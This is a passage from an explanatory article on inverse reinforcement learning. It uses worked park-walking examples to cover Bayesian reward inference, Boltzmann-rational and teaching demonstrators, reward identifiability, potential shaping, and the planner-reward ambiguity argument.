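# Suboptimal demonstrators and optimal teaching in inverse reinforcement learning

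## How a learner infers a reward, and three kinds of demonstrator

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a learner, usually a computer program or a robot, infers what someone wants from what they do. The result is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, high for what the person is after and low for what they avoid. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function, and the machine works out by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, for complex tasks, it can be very hard to write a reward function that reliably produces the intended behaviour. Learning the function from demonstrations is one way around this difficulty.

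*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides learning from demonstrations into copying the demonstrator's behaviour and recovering the hidden objective behind it, which is IRL. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly after watching an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's turns can fail at any junction the expert never visited, whereas one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never been shown.

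All of this depends on an assumption about the demonstrator, the person whose behaviour the learner observes. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the problem for demonstrators who already behave optimally. Many don't, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, write that the reasons include limited skill, resource constraints and corrupted data. Their example is robot operators of uneven proficiency. Other demonstrators perform the task less efficiently on purpose. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, describe a cook who is teaching a novice to prepare chicken and makes sure the novice sees her wash her hands after touching the raw meat. An unskilled cook would also take longer than necessary, but for a different reason, so a learner should draw different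 conclusions from the two.

### Rewards, values and regret

Researchers usually model the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states (the situations the demonstrator can be in), actions, probabilities for which state follows each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

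An example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) can illustrate all the definitions. A robot watches a person walk through a park. It knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on, and it has to find out whether the grass is too. The rewards, probabilities and counts below are original arithmetic adapted from that example, not results from the paper.

Suppose the walker starts at a fork. Her first step takes her onto either the grass or the pavement, and her second takes her to the park gate, where she stays. She earns a reward of 1 for each time step at the gate and 0 for a step on the pavement. A step on the grass earns 0 if grass is permitted and −2 if it is forbidden. The discount factor is 0.9.

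A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and it may involve chance: "take the pavement at the fork" is one policy, "toss a coin at the fork" is another. The value of a policy is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from following it:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

On the pavement route the walker collects nothing for two time steps and then 1 at every step, so the value is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. The route over permitted grass has the same value. Crossing forbidden grass lowers the value by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, to 6.3. Q is the value of taking a particular action now and acting optimally afterwards, so at the fork Q is 8.1 for the pavement, and for the grass it is 8.1 if the grass is permitted and 6.3 if it is forbidden.

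The same calculation can be done with visit frequencies. A policy's occupancy is the share of the agent's time spent in each state, with later visits discounted and the shares scaled to add up to 1. (More generally, as in the work of Kim and colleagues, it counts pairs of states and actions.) A walker who crosses the grass has an occupancy of 0.1 at the fork, 0.09 on the grass and 0.81 at the gate. When the grass is forbidden, multiplying each share by its state's reward and adding the results gives 0.81 − 0.18 = 0.63, and dividing by 1 − γ gives 6.3 again. Occupancy is useful for IRL because it describes what the walker did separately from what it was worth, so her shares are the same whether the grass is permitted or forbidden.

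The demonstrator's suboptimality gap is the best achievable value minus the value of what she did. The learner's regret is the reward it loses by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Suppose the robot later starts from another corner of the park, where the pavement route takes one step more than the grass route. The pavement is now worth 7.29, against 8.1 for permitted grass and 6.3 for forbidden grass. A robot that wrongly believes the grass is forbidden takes the pavement and has a regret of 0.81, while one that wrongly believes it is permitted crosses the grass and has a regret of 0.99. Even a demonstrator with a gap of zero can leave the robot with either regret if her walks did not show whether the grass was permitted.

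### From behaviour to a belief about the reward

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the demonstrator's actions as evidence in the ordinary statistical sense. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function R before it has seen anything. It then updates by Bayes' theorem:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(behaviour | R)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The learner computes the product for every candidate and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior. The prior can include what is already known about the task. For tasks where an agent has to reach a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior under which most states have low rewards and a few have high ones.

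Assumptions about the demonstrator enter through the last factor, P(behaviour | R). To fill it in, the learner needs a rule that takes a reward function and returns the behaviour this particular demonstrator would produce under it. Skalse and Abate call such a rule a behavioural model, and stress that an IRL algorithm cannot do without one. Two learners with the same prior can watch the same walk and end up with different posteriors, because they hold different behavioural models. (Even the correct model may leave several rewards in play, since different rewards can lead to identical behaviour.)

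The most common behavioural model is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The rationality parameter β sets how closely the demonstrator's behaviour tracks value. At β = 0 she picks at random, and in the limit of infinite β she always takes the best action, splitting ties evenly. In between, the more value a mistake loses, the less often she makes it. At the fork, the chance that she steps on forbidden grass is 1 / (1 + exp(1.8β)), which is 50% at β = 0, 14% at β = 1 and under half a per cent at β = 3. If the grass is permitted, the two routes tie, and she uses the grass half the time whatever β is.

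Ramachandran and Amir write α for β and describe it as the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Ho and colleagues divide by a parameter λ instead of multiplying, so a larger λ means a noisier demonstrator. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts the formula as the standard model of the expert. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use it to treat many kinds of human feedback, not only demonstrations, as approximately rational choices from a set of options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful. Bayes' theorem does not require this formula, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which uses Boltzmann rationality, notes that models of specific irrationalities could replace it.

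Ramachandran and Amir calculate the probability of a sequence of actions by multiplying the probabilities of the individual choices. They can do this because they assume that the expert always tries to maximise reward, without exploring, and that her policy is fixed. The first assumption may not hold for a teacher, who has an aim besides the task reward, and the second does not hold for a beginner who improves with practice.

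A learner can calculate the posterior by hand when there are two candidate rewards, but it has to sample when every state has a separate unknown reward. Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk algorithm starts from a random reward function on a grid and proposes a small change to it. It then checks whether the current policy is still optimal under the new reward, updates the policy if necessary, and accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the two posterior probabilities. Using the ratio avoids the difficult calculation of the constant that makes the posterior sum to 1. After many steps, the average of the visited reward functions approximates the posterior mean.

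Ramachandran and Amir prove that a learner minimises its expected regret by following the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function. Suppose the robot in the far corner of the park gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3. The mean reward of grass is then −4/3, and the shortcut is worth 8.1 − 0.9 × 4/3 = 6.9. The pavement is worth 7.29, so the robot should go round. Its expected regret is 0.27, because there is a one-in-three chance that grass is not forbidden and the shortcut would have been worth 0.81 more.

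Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states. The demonstrators were somewhat suboptimal simulated agents: one stopped learning before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their method recovered both rewards and policies substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm. This is decent evidence for allowing for error in the behavioural model. It is much weaker evidence that people err in the Boltzmann way, since these demonstrators were programs with mild and regular flaws. Skalse and Abate also cite observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions.

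### Three demonstrators on the grass

A literal demonstrator pursues the task reward and ignores how her behaviour affects the learner. An expert is a literal demonstrator who pursues that reward optimally. A suboptimal demonstrator earns less than the maximum because of noise, bias, ignorance or limited skill. A teacher chooses her behaviour at least partly for what the learner will infer from it. These categories can overlap, since a literal demonstrator or a teacher can also be suboptimal. The calculation is easier with cases that don't overlap, so its literal demonstrator is an expert.

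All three walkers stand at the original fork, where both routes take equally long. The literal walker crosses permitted grass half the time, because she has no reason to prefer either route, and never crosses forbidden grass. The teacher, as in Milli and Dragan's scene, always crosses the grass if it is permitted, to signal that it is, and otherwise keeps to the pavement. The suboptimal walker, an addition to their scene, behaves like the literal one except that she crosses forbidden grass 20% of the time, which corresponds to a Boltzmann β of about 0.77. The learner starts with a probability of 1/2 that the grass is forbidden and has the correct model of each walker.

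| Demonstrator | Uses grass if permitted | Uses grass if forbidden | Probability of "forbidden" after one pavement walk | Walks needed for 95% confidence when grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 50% | 0% | 0.67 | 5 |
| Suboptimal | 50% | 20% | 0.62 | about 15 |
| Teacher | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |

If the literal walker takes the pavement once, that walk had a probability of 1 if the grass is forbidden and 1/2 if it is permitted, so the posterior for "forbidden" is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3. The odds have gone from 1:1 to 2:1, and each further pavement walk doubles them. Confidence of 95% requires odds of 19:1, which takes five walks, since four give 16:1 and five give 32:1.

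The teacher's walk along the pavement looks exactly the same, but it shows at once that the grass is forbidden. If the grass were permitted, she would have walked on it, so the probability of seeing her on the pavement would have been zero. The extra information comes entirely from what she would have done otherwise, and only a learner that knows she is teaching can use it.

For the suboptimal walker the posterior after one pavement walk is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 0.62. That is not far below the literal figure, but the difference in the last column is large because some of her later walks are evidence against "forbidden". Evidence from separate walks adds up when expressed as logarithms of the odds. Each pavement walk adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 in favour of "forbidden", and each slip onto the grass subtracts 0.916. If the grass really is forbidden, the average gain per walk is 0.8 × 0.470 − 0.2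 × 0.916 = 0.193. At this average pace, reaching the target of ln 19 = 2.94 takes 2.94 / 0.193, or about 15 walks. Seven clean walks in a row are enough, which happens about one time in five, while a couple of early slips can make the wait much longer.

If the grass is permitted, the learner finds out the first time the literal walker steps on it, which takes two walks on average. Until then, her walks on the pavement mislead the learner, which gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.8 after two of them. The teacher again needs one walk. With the suboptimal walker, a single step on the grass raises the probability of "permitted" only to 0.71, since it might have been a slip, and the learner needs about 13 walks to reach 95%. A correct model of this walker keeps the learner from reading too much into her slips, but it can't recover the information lost because of them.

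### Reward lost through failure and reward given up to inform

Teaching required no loss of reward at that fork, because the two routes were equally good. If the route over the grass is one step longer, the pavement is still worth 8.1, but permitted grass is worth only 7.29. An expert who ignores the learner then takes the pavement every time, whether or not the grass is permitted. A learner with the right model of her therefore keeps its probability that the grass is permitted at 1/2, however many walks it sees. A teacher can show the robot that the grass is permitted by crossing it once, which gives up 0.81 in reward.

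Her suboptimality gap on that walk is 0.81. The clumsy walker who strays onto forbidden grass at the original fork has a gap of 1.8. Judged by reward alone, both performed worse than the expert, and the size of the gap doesn't show whether a demonstrator failed or was explaining something. Teaching can be conspicuously inefficient. Ho and colleagues derive from their model of teaching that a demonstrator will loop back and repeat a move that points clearly to her goal when extra steps reduce reward only slightly. This would look like dithering to an observer who expected efficient behaviour.

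In the model of teaching that Milli and Dragan adopt from a 2018 paper by Ho and colleagues, the teacher maximises the task reward plus κ times the increase in a literal learner's belief in the true reward function. The weight κ sets how much task reward she will give up to inform the learner, and at κ = 0 she maximises the task reward alone. Once the learner is certain of the true reward function, that belief can't increase further, so the teacher goes back to the efficient route, whereas the clumsy walker still steps on forbidden grass one time in five.

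The robot's gains can also make up for the teacher's sacrifice. Without the lesson, the robot in the far corner of the park would still be at even odds. It would value the shortcut at 7.2 and the pavement at 7.29, so it would go round and lose 0.81 on every trip. The teacher also lost 0.81 on her single detour, so if her reward and the robot's count equally, the robot's first trip makes up for her loss and each later trip is a gain. The clumsy walker's loss of 1.8 on forbidden grass brought no such benefit, because her slip pushed even a well-informed learner towards the wrong answer.

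## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Suppose a learner watches an expert who makes no mistakes and isn't trying to teach, until it knows what she does in every state. Even if it also knows how the environment works and how she discounts later rewards, many reward functions remain possible, and some of them would make a robot behave very badly. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of this kind would determine the reward.

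### The constraints from a perfect demonstrator

Ng and Russell started from what optimality means. In every state s, the action π(s) that the expert takes is at least as good as any alternative a:

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

To turn this into a statement about rewards, attach a reward to each state, as in the park. Write R for the list of these rewards, V for the list of values under the expert's policy, and P_π for the table of probabilities with which she moves from each state to each other state. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever she goes next, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. An alternative action a has its own table, P_a. Both actions collect the reward of the current state, so they differ only in where they lead, and the expert's destination must be worth at least as much. That is P_πV ≥ P_aV,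 or, after substituting for V,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every action a. This is one inequality for each state and alternative action, and the learner knows everything in it except R. It is enough to check single changes of action, because a policy that no such change can improve is optimal.

At the original fork in the park, where both routes take two steps, these inequalities reduce to one. The fork is the only place where the walker has a choice, and the value of the gate appears on both sides and cancels. If she always takes the pavement, the learner can conclude that the reward for pavement is at least as high as the reward for grass, but not how large the difference is. It also learns nothing about the reward at the gate, although she goes there every time, because both routes end there.

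A constant reward satisfies every inequality in every environment. If every state has the same reward c, every state has the value c / (1 − γ), so all actions are equally good and the two sides of each inequality are equal. Under this reward, the walker has no preference between the pavement and the grass and just happens to take the pavement. A robot that adopted it would have no reason to stay off the grass.

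Replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" would exclude the constant reward. But it would still allow a reward function under which grass is worse by a millionth, and it would wrongly exclude real ties. Ng and Russell instead chose the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to settle on one answer, but it adds an assumption, since experts with weak and strong preferences can behave identically.

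### The geometry of the feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour and the assumptions about the demonstrator. Kim and colleagues describe its shape in terms of occupancies. Each policy's occupancy is a point with one coordinate for each state-action pair, and these points fill a flat-sided solid. A reward function gives a direction, and the best policies are those whose points lie furthest in that direction.

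IRL works backwards from the expert's point d_e to the directions in which no other point lies further:

r · (d_e − d) ≥ 0 for every achievable occupancy d

These directions form the normal cone at d_e. Doubling every reward keeps the direction the same, so Kim and colleagues consider only reward functions whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. This fixes the scale but still allows a constant reward. The shares of any policy sum to 1, so a constant reward gives every policy the same value and is in the normal cone at every point.

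At the original fork, walkers differ only in how they divide one step between pavement and grass. The achievable occupancies therefore form a line segment from "always pavement" to "always grass". A walker at the pavement end is compatible with half of all reward functions, those that rate pavement at least as highly as grass. A walker who sometimes takes each route is inside the segment, and neither end can be better than her point, so pavement and grass must have equal reward. The literal expert who crosses permitted grass half the time therefore narrows down the possible rewards much more than one who never leaves the pavement.

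Kim and colleagues also give a test for whether a reward function belongs to the feasible set. The learner looks for a number v(s) for each state s such that, for every action, v(s) is at least the action's reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state. Then v(s) is an upper limit on what anyone could earn from s. If the limit at the start equals what the expert earned, nobody could have done better, so the reward function is feasible. These conditions are all linear, so standard software can check them. Allowing a gap between the limit and the expert's earnings extends the test to imperfect demonstrators.

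### Reward changes that leave behaviour the same

Some changes to a reward function make no difference to behaviour even when the demonstrator's choices depend on exact values. The most important is potential shaping, in which each state s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and the reward for moving from s to s′ becomes

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A three-state example, adapted from one by Skalse and Abate with new numbers, shows the effect. A walker at the start can go straight to the gate for a reward of 1. She can also stop at a kiosk, earning 0 for the step to the kiosk and 2 for the step from there to the gate. The walk ends at the gate. We then give the kiosk a potential of −10 and the other two states a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9.

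| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to gate | 1 | 1 |
| Start to kiosk | 0 | −9 |
| Kiosk to gate | 2 | 12 |
| Value of the kiosk route at γ = 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Value of the kiosk route at γ = 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

The shaped reward describes someone who hates walking to the kiosk and loves leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for walking there and the bonus for leaving cancel exactly, so the kiosk is better by 0.8 under both reward functions.

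The same cancellation happens on every path. A step into a state adds γΦ for that state, and the next step subtracts Φ, which discounting reduces to γΦ. Only the potential of the first state is left, so Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the best. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the numerator and denominator of the choice formula both gain a factor exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. With β = 1, the walker stops at the kiosk 69% of the time under either reward function.

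A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, another standard model of noisy behaviour, maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ( rₜ + αH(π(sₜ)) ) ]

where H is entropy, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices, and α is its weight. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator errs in each choice but evaluates it as if she will act optimally afterwards. The maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator allows for her own later randomness. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with connections. An optimal traveller takes the faster route, while someone who might miss a connection may well prefer the direct train.

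For both of these noisy models, Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and by what they call S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. It also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. An optimal demonstrator's behaviour stays the same under many more changes to the reward, because any change that keeps the same actions optimal leaves it unaffected.

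| Change to the reward function | Optimal behaviour | Boltzmann or maximum-causal-entropy behaviour | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same constant everywhere | Same | Same | Same |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution between outcomes of an action | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiplication by a positive constant | Same | Different, if β or α stays fixed | Same |
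| Reordering options that are never best | Same | Different | Different |

Unlimited data from a noisy demonstrator can therefore reveal more than unlimited data from a perfect one. A Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 steps on forbidden grass 14% of the time at the original fork. The log odds of choosing pavement over grass are 1.8, which is β times the difference in value, so a learner that knows β and γ can calculate that the reward for grass is 2 lower than for pavement. The expert never steps on the grass, which reveals only that grass is no better than pavement. Slips slowed the learner down in the earlier comparison, where it had just two candidate rewards to choose between, but they help it measure how bad something is, because worse slips are rarer. However, the learner's estimate depends on the exact form of the noise.

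### When the remaining ambiguity does harm

The ambiguity left by the two noisy models is harmless if the robot will act in the same environment where it watched the demonstrator, with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that every reward function the robot could settle on then ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. This result requires the demonstrator to fit the model, an assumption they call unrealistic for people.

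The learner gets less information from an optimal demonstrator. It can recover the right set of optimal policies only if it knows that she uses every optimal action at least some of the time. Then the fact that she never walks on the grass shows that grass is worse. If she might habitually take one of several equally good routes, the constant reward is still possible and the robot may wander onto the grass. Even an expert who uses every optimal action reveals almost nothing about how the options she rejects rank against each other. Suppose the park also has a flower bed, and the robot is too clumsy to stay on the pavement all the time. It would need to know whether straying onto the grass or the flowers is worse, and an expert who never strays can't show it which.

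A change of environment can make any of this ambiguity harmful. Skalse and Abate imagine a robot on a slippery grid whose edges wrap round. When it tries to move right, it lands directly to the right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. One way to fill in their example is with two reward functions. The first gives 1 for landing on any of the three squares on the right. The second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal. Both reverse the signs for the squares on the left and give 0 for straight up or down. Trying to move right yields an average reward of 1 under both functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. We can't tell the two apart from any behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the robot goes exactly where it aims, going right is best under the first function and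 going left is best under the second. A robot that has learned the wrong one gets 2 less reward on every step than it could have.

In the kiosk example, changing the discount factor can make a robot choose the worse route. At γ = 0.8, the kiosk route is truly worth 1.6, but its value under the shaped reward is 0.6, less than the 1 for going straight to the gate. A robot that plans with the shaped reward therefore skips the kiosk and has a regret of 0.6. Making the change smaller doesn't prevent this, because the potential can be larger in magnitude. With a potential of −100, the kiosk route's value under the shaped reward is still 1.8 at the original discount factor, but it falls to 0.78 when the discount factor is lowered to 0.89.

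Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. They prove that after any change in the dynamics, even in a single state, reward functions compatible with the old behaviour can be as much as 1 apart in the new environment. Changing the discount factor has the same effect if the agent's actions influence which states it reaches. Both results hold for all three standard demonstrators.

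These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that learned rewards usually fail in a new place. A prior that favours small or simple rewards would give little weight to a reward function with large, exactly cancelling values for the kiosk. Skalse and Abate accept that a learner with good reason to expect a simple reward needs guarantees only within the set of simple rewards. The slippery-floor example is harder to dismiss because neither of its reward functions is extreme. A learner could avoid the ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and so that where the robot lands doesn't matter. But if the second reward function were the true one, that learner would go the wrong way on the dry floor.

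### Watching the same person in several environments

Two reward functions that produce the same optimal behaviour in one environment may produce different behaviour in another. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, summarise earlier work by Amin and Singh, who distinguished two sources of ambiguity. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is optimal. The second comes from observing too few environments, and Amin and Singh found that a learner could resolve it by observing optimal behaviour across a class of environments that contains all possible dynamics.

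The park can show how extra environments narrow down a reward. Suppose the learner knows that pavement earns 0 and the gate earns 1 per time step, and wants to find the cost c of stepping on the grass. It watches an expert with γ = 0.9 at several forks where the pavement route takes n steps longer than the grass route. Going round delays her arrival by n steps, so she does it only if c is at least γ + γ² + … + γⁿ. The threshold is 0.9 for one extra step, 1.71 for two and 2.44 for three. If the true cost is 2, she goes round when the detour is one or two steps and crosses the grass when it is three. The learner can conclude that the cost lies between 1.71 and 2.44. (A teacher who could choose the forks would go straight to the two- and three-step detours.)

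Someone with a different discount factor has different thresholds. A less patient expert with γ = 0.8 and the same rewards puts less value on reaching the gate late, and her three-step threshold is 1.95. She goes round, so the cost must be at least 1.95, which is a narrower range than before even though the park is the same.

If rewards may depend on the next state, observing behaviour under new dynamics can't reveal potential shaping, because the potentials cancel whatever the transition probabilities are, but observing it under a second discount factor can. At γ = 0.8, a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 stops at the kiosk 65% of the time under the original reward and 40% under the shaped one, so enough observations will distinguish the two rewards. If rewards depend only on the current state, shaping is no longer a problem once the dynamics vary enough. The term γΦ(s′) would make a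 state's reward depend on where the walker goes next unless Φ is the same everywhere, in which case shaping only adds a constant.

Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch similarly reduced the ambiguity for maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators by combining information from several environments. All these approaches require that the same reward applies in each environment and that the learner knows each demonstrator's discount factor. Covering all possible dynamics is more a theoretical condition than a practical way to collect data, but a few well-chosen environments can still rule out many candidate rewards, as the detours do.

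### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

So far the learner has known how the demonstrator turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner contains all her skill, biases and confusion. It is the same kind of object as a behavioural model, but the learner now has to infer it along with the reward.

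They give the learner complete knowledge of the environment and of the person's policy π, so that lack of data can't be the problem. Any pair with p(R) = π is then a possible explanation. For the walker who takes short detours around the grass but crosses it to avoid long ones, the explanations include the following.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a robot would do with that reward |
|---|---|---|
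| Maximises her reward | To reach the gate, at a cost of 2 for grass | Go to the gate and weigh the grass against the detour |
| Minimises her reward | To stay away from the gate and walk on grass | Avoid the gate and seek out the grass |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything at all |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | Copy her, mistakes included |

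The minimiser is one case of a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p with reward −R does what p would do with −(−R), which is R, so (−p, −R) and (p, R) produce identical behaviour. More detours won't help the learner, because the minimiser with the opposite reward takes the same route at every fork the learner could try. This ambiguity therefore differs from those Amin and Singh addressed.

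Behaviour alone puts no restriction on the reward. Any reward function is compatible with the behaviour π if the demonstrator acts from a fixed habit, meaning that its planner returns π whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show how large the robot's regret could be. For any policy the robot might adopt, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. To see why, take the reward function R with the largest gap in expected reward between its best and worst policies. This gap is the largest possible regret. Under R, the robot's policy is either at least half the gap below the best policy or at least half the gap above the worst. In the second case, switching to −R makes the worst policy the best, so the robot's policy is now at least half the gap below the best. A learner that considers every planner can't rule out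 R or −R, so no policy guarantees it less than half of the largest possible regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't select the right pair

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this would work here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

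The first step of their argument is that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward gives the policy and takes very little extra code. The next step is to build the odd explanations from the policy. The habit pair needs the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward. The pair that rewards her for doing what she does needs the policy, a check of whether an action matches it, and a search for the highest immediate reward. Both pairs are only slightly longer than the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations available. The minimiser's pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as complex as the true pair.

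Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that any pair matching human judgements of what people want, and of where they go wrong, is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs. They can't prove this without a formal definition of a reasonable pair, and such a definition would probably solve the original problem. Their evidence is that human biases are detailed and hard to summarise. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Even if the conjecture is wrong and a reasonable pair is as simple as the simplest ones, simplicity would still not single it out.

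The proof also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as the single character 0 and every alternative takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, changing a sign and finding the best action in a list. This requirement is mild because ordinary programming languages meet it.

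However, pairs of "about the same complexity" can still differ greatly in prior probability. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits makes one pair about a thousand times as probable as another. Such a prior could therefore strongly favour either the maximiser or the minimiser. Which one it favours depends on details of the programming language that have nothing to do with the person, and no amount of watching her would correct a wrong result.

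Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Asking only for a simple reward doesn't remove it either, because the habit pair has the simplest possible reward. Asking only for a simple planner also fails, because picking the highest immediate reward is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the pure odd pairs, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a person who acts from habit in some states and for immediate reward in the others.

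### Assumptions and evidence that can separate them

The argument applies to a learner that considers any planner and chooses between them only by simplicity. Practical IRL methods consider fewer planners. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with a positive β excludes planners that minimise the reward or ignore it, and Skalse and Abate's results then apply in full. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that existing methods can do well on many well-specified problems, but they argue that the learner can't get the crucial assumption from the behaviour itself. They call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational and which rewards are likely.

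Even a weak assumption about the reward can rule out some planners. Suppose the learner knows that the walker wants to reach the gate, perhaps because she lives on the other side. She does reach it, so she isn't minimising her reward on the way there. If she plans in the same way throughout the park, she isn't minimising it when she avoids the grass either. More generally, a learner that knows the reward in some tasks can study the planner there and use it to infer the reward in others, provided the planner stays the same. Another option is to start with a noisily rational planner and adjust it to fit the data, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a promising first try.

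Asking the walker what she wants doesn't avoid the problem by itself. Her answer is one more action, and a planner that makes her say the opposite of what she wants fits it just as well. Teaching has the same problem, because treating a demonstration as a lesson means assuming that the demonstrator wants to inform the learner and roughly knows how. Both assumptions are usually reasonable between people. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and didn't come from observation.

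Evidence about how someone reaches her decisions can also distinguish between explanations that predict the same actions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob has been betting with great confidence, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him, and in this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites. One possible program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call here, but someone who can read the code can tell whether Alice wants the money.

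This works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest. With a human Alice, the learner would have to find out what the corresponding patterns in her brain represent. In practice, most observers would watch how she plays when she already knows Bob's hand, and would probably get the right answer. But they would be assuming she plans the same way in both games, which her play alone can't confirm.

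## Learning from imperfect demonstrators with a model of their errors

A learner can't separate what a demonstrator wants from how she plans using behaviour alone, so it has to assume something about her errors. It can assume only their general form, for example that worse errors are rarer, and estimate the rest from the demonstrations.

### Fitting a rationality parameter

The simplest error model has one unknown, the Boltzmann parameter β. Suppose the learner knows the reward because it has read a sign forbidding the grass at the original fork. The suboptimal walker still steps on the grass in 20% of her walks. The log odds of pavement over grass, ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, equal β times the difference in value between them, which is 1.8, so β is 0.77.

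With many states and actions, the learner looks for the β that makes the observed choices most probable. The logarithm of the Boltzmann formula changes with β at the rate

Q(s, a) − Σ P(a′ | s) Q(s, a′)

For each choice the demonstrator made, the learner takes the value of her action and subtracts the average value of the actions the model predicted. It then adds up these differences over all her choices. The learner should raise β if the total is positive, which means she did better than the model predicted, and lower it if the total is negative.

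When the reward is also unknown, the learner may be unable to tell it apart from β. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by differences in value, so a β of 0.77 with a grass penalty of 2 predicts the same slips as a β of 1.54 with a penalty of 1. If the learner knows the reward at the gate, it can estimate β and the grass penalty separately by watching the walker at a second fork where the pavement route is longer, because the penalty for the extra delay is known.

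People may also be careful at some junctions and distracted at others. A separate β for each state would allow for this, but it would discard much of the evidence. If β at the fork could be any positive number, a slip rate of 20% would be compatible with any positive cost, and the learner could conclude only that pavement is better than grass. One β per demonstrator is a compromise that allows for differences in skill while still linking each person's choices.

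### Estimating expertise and reward together

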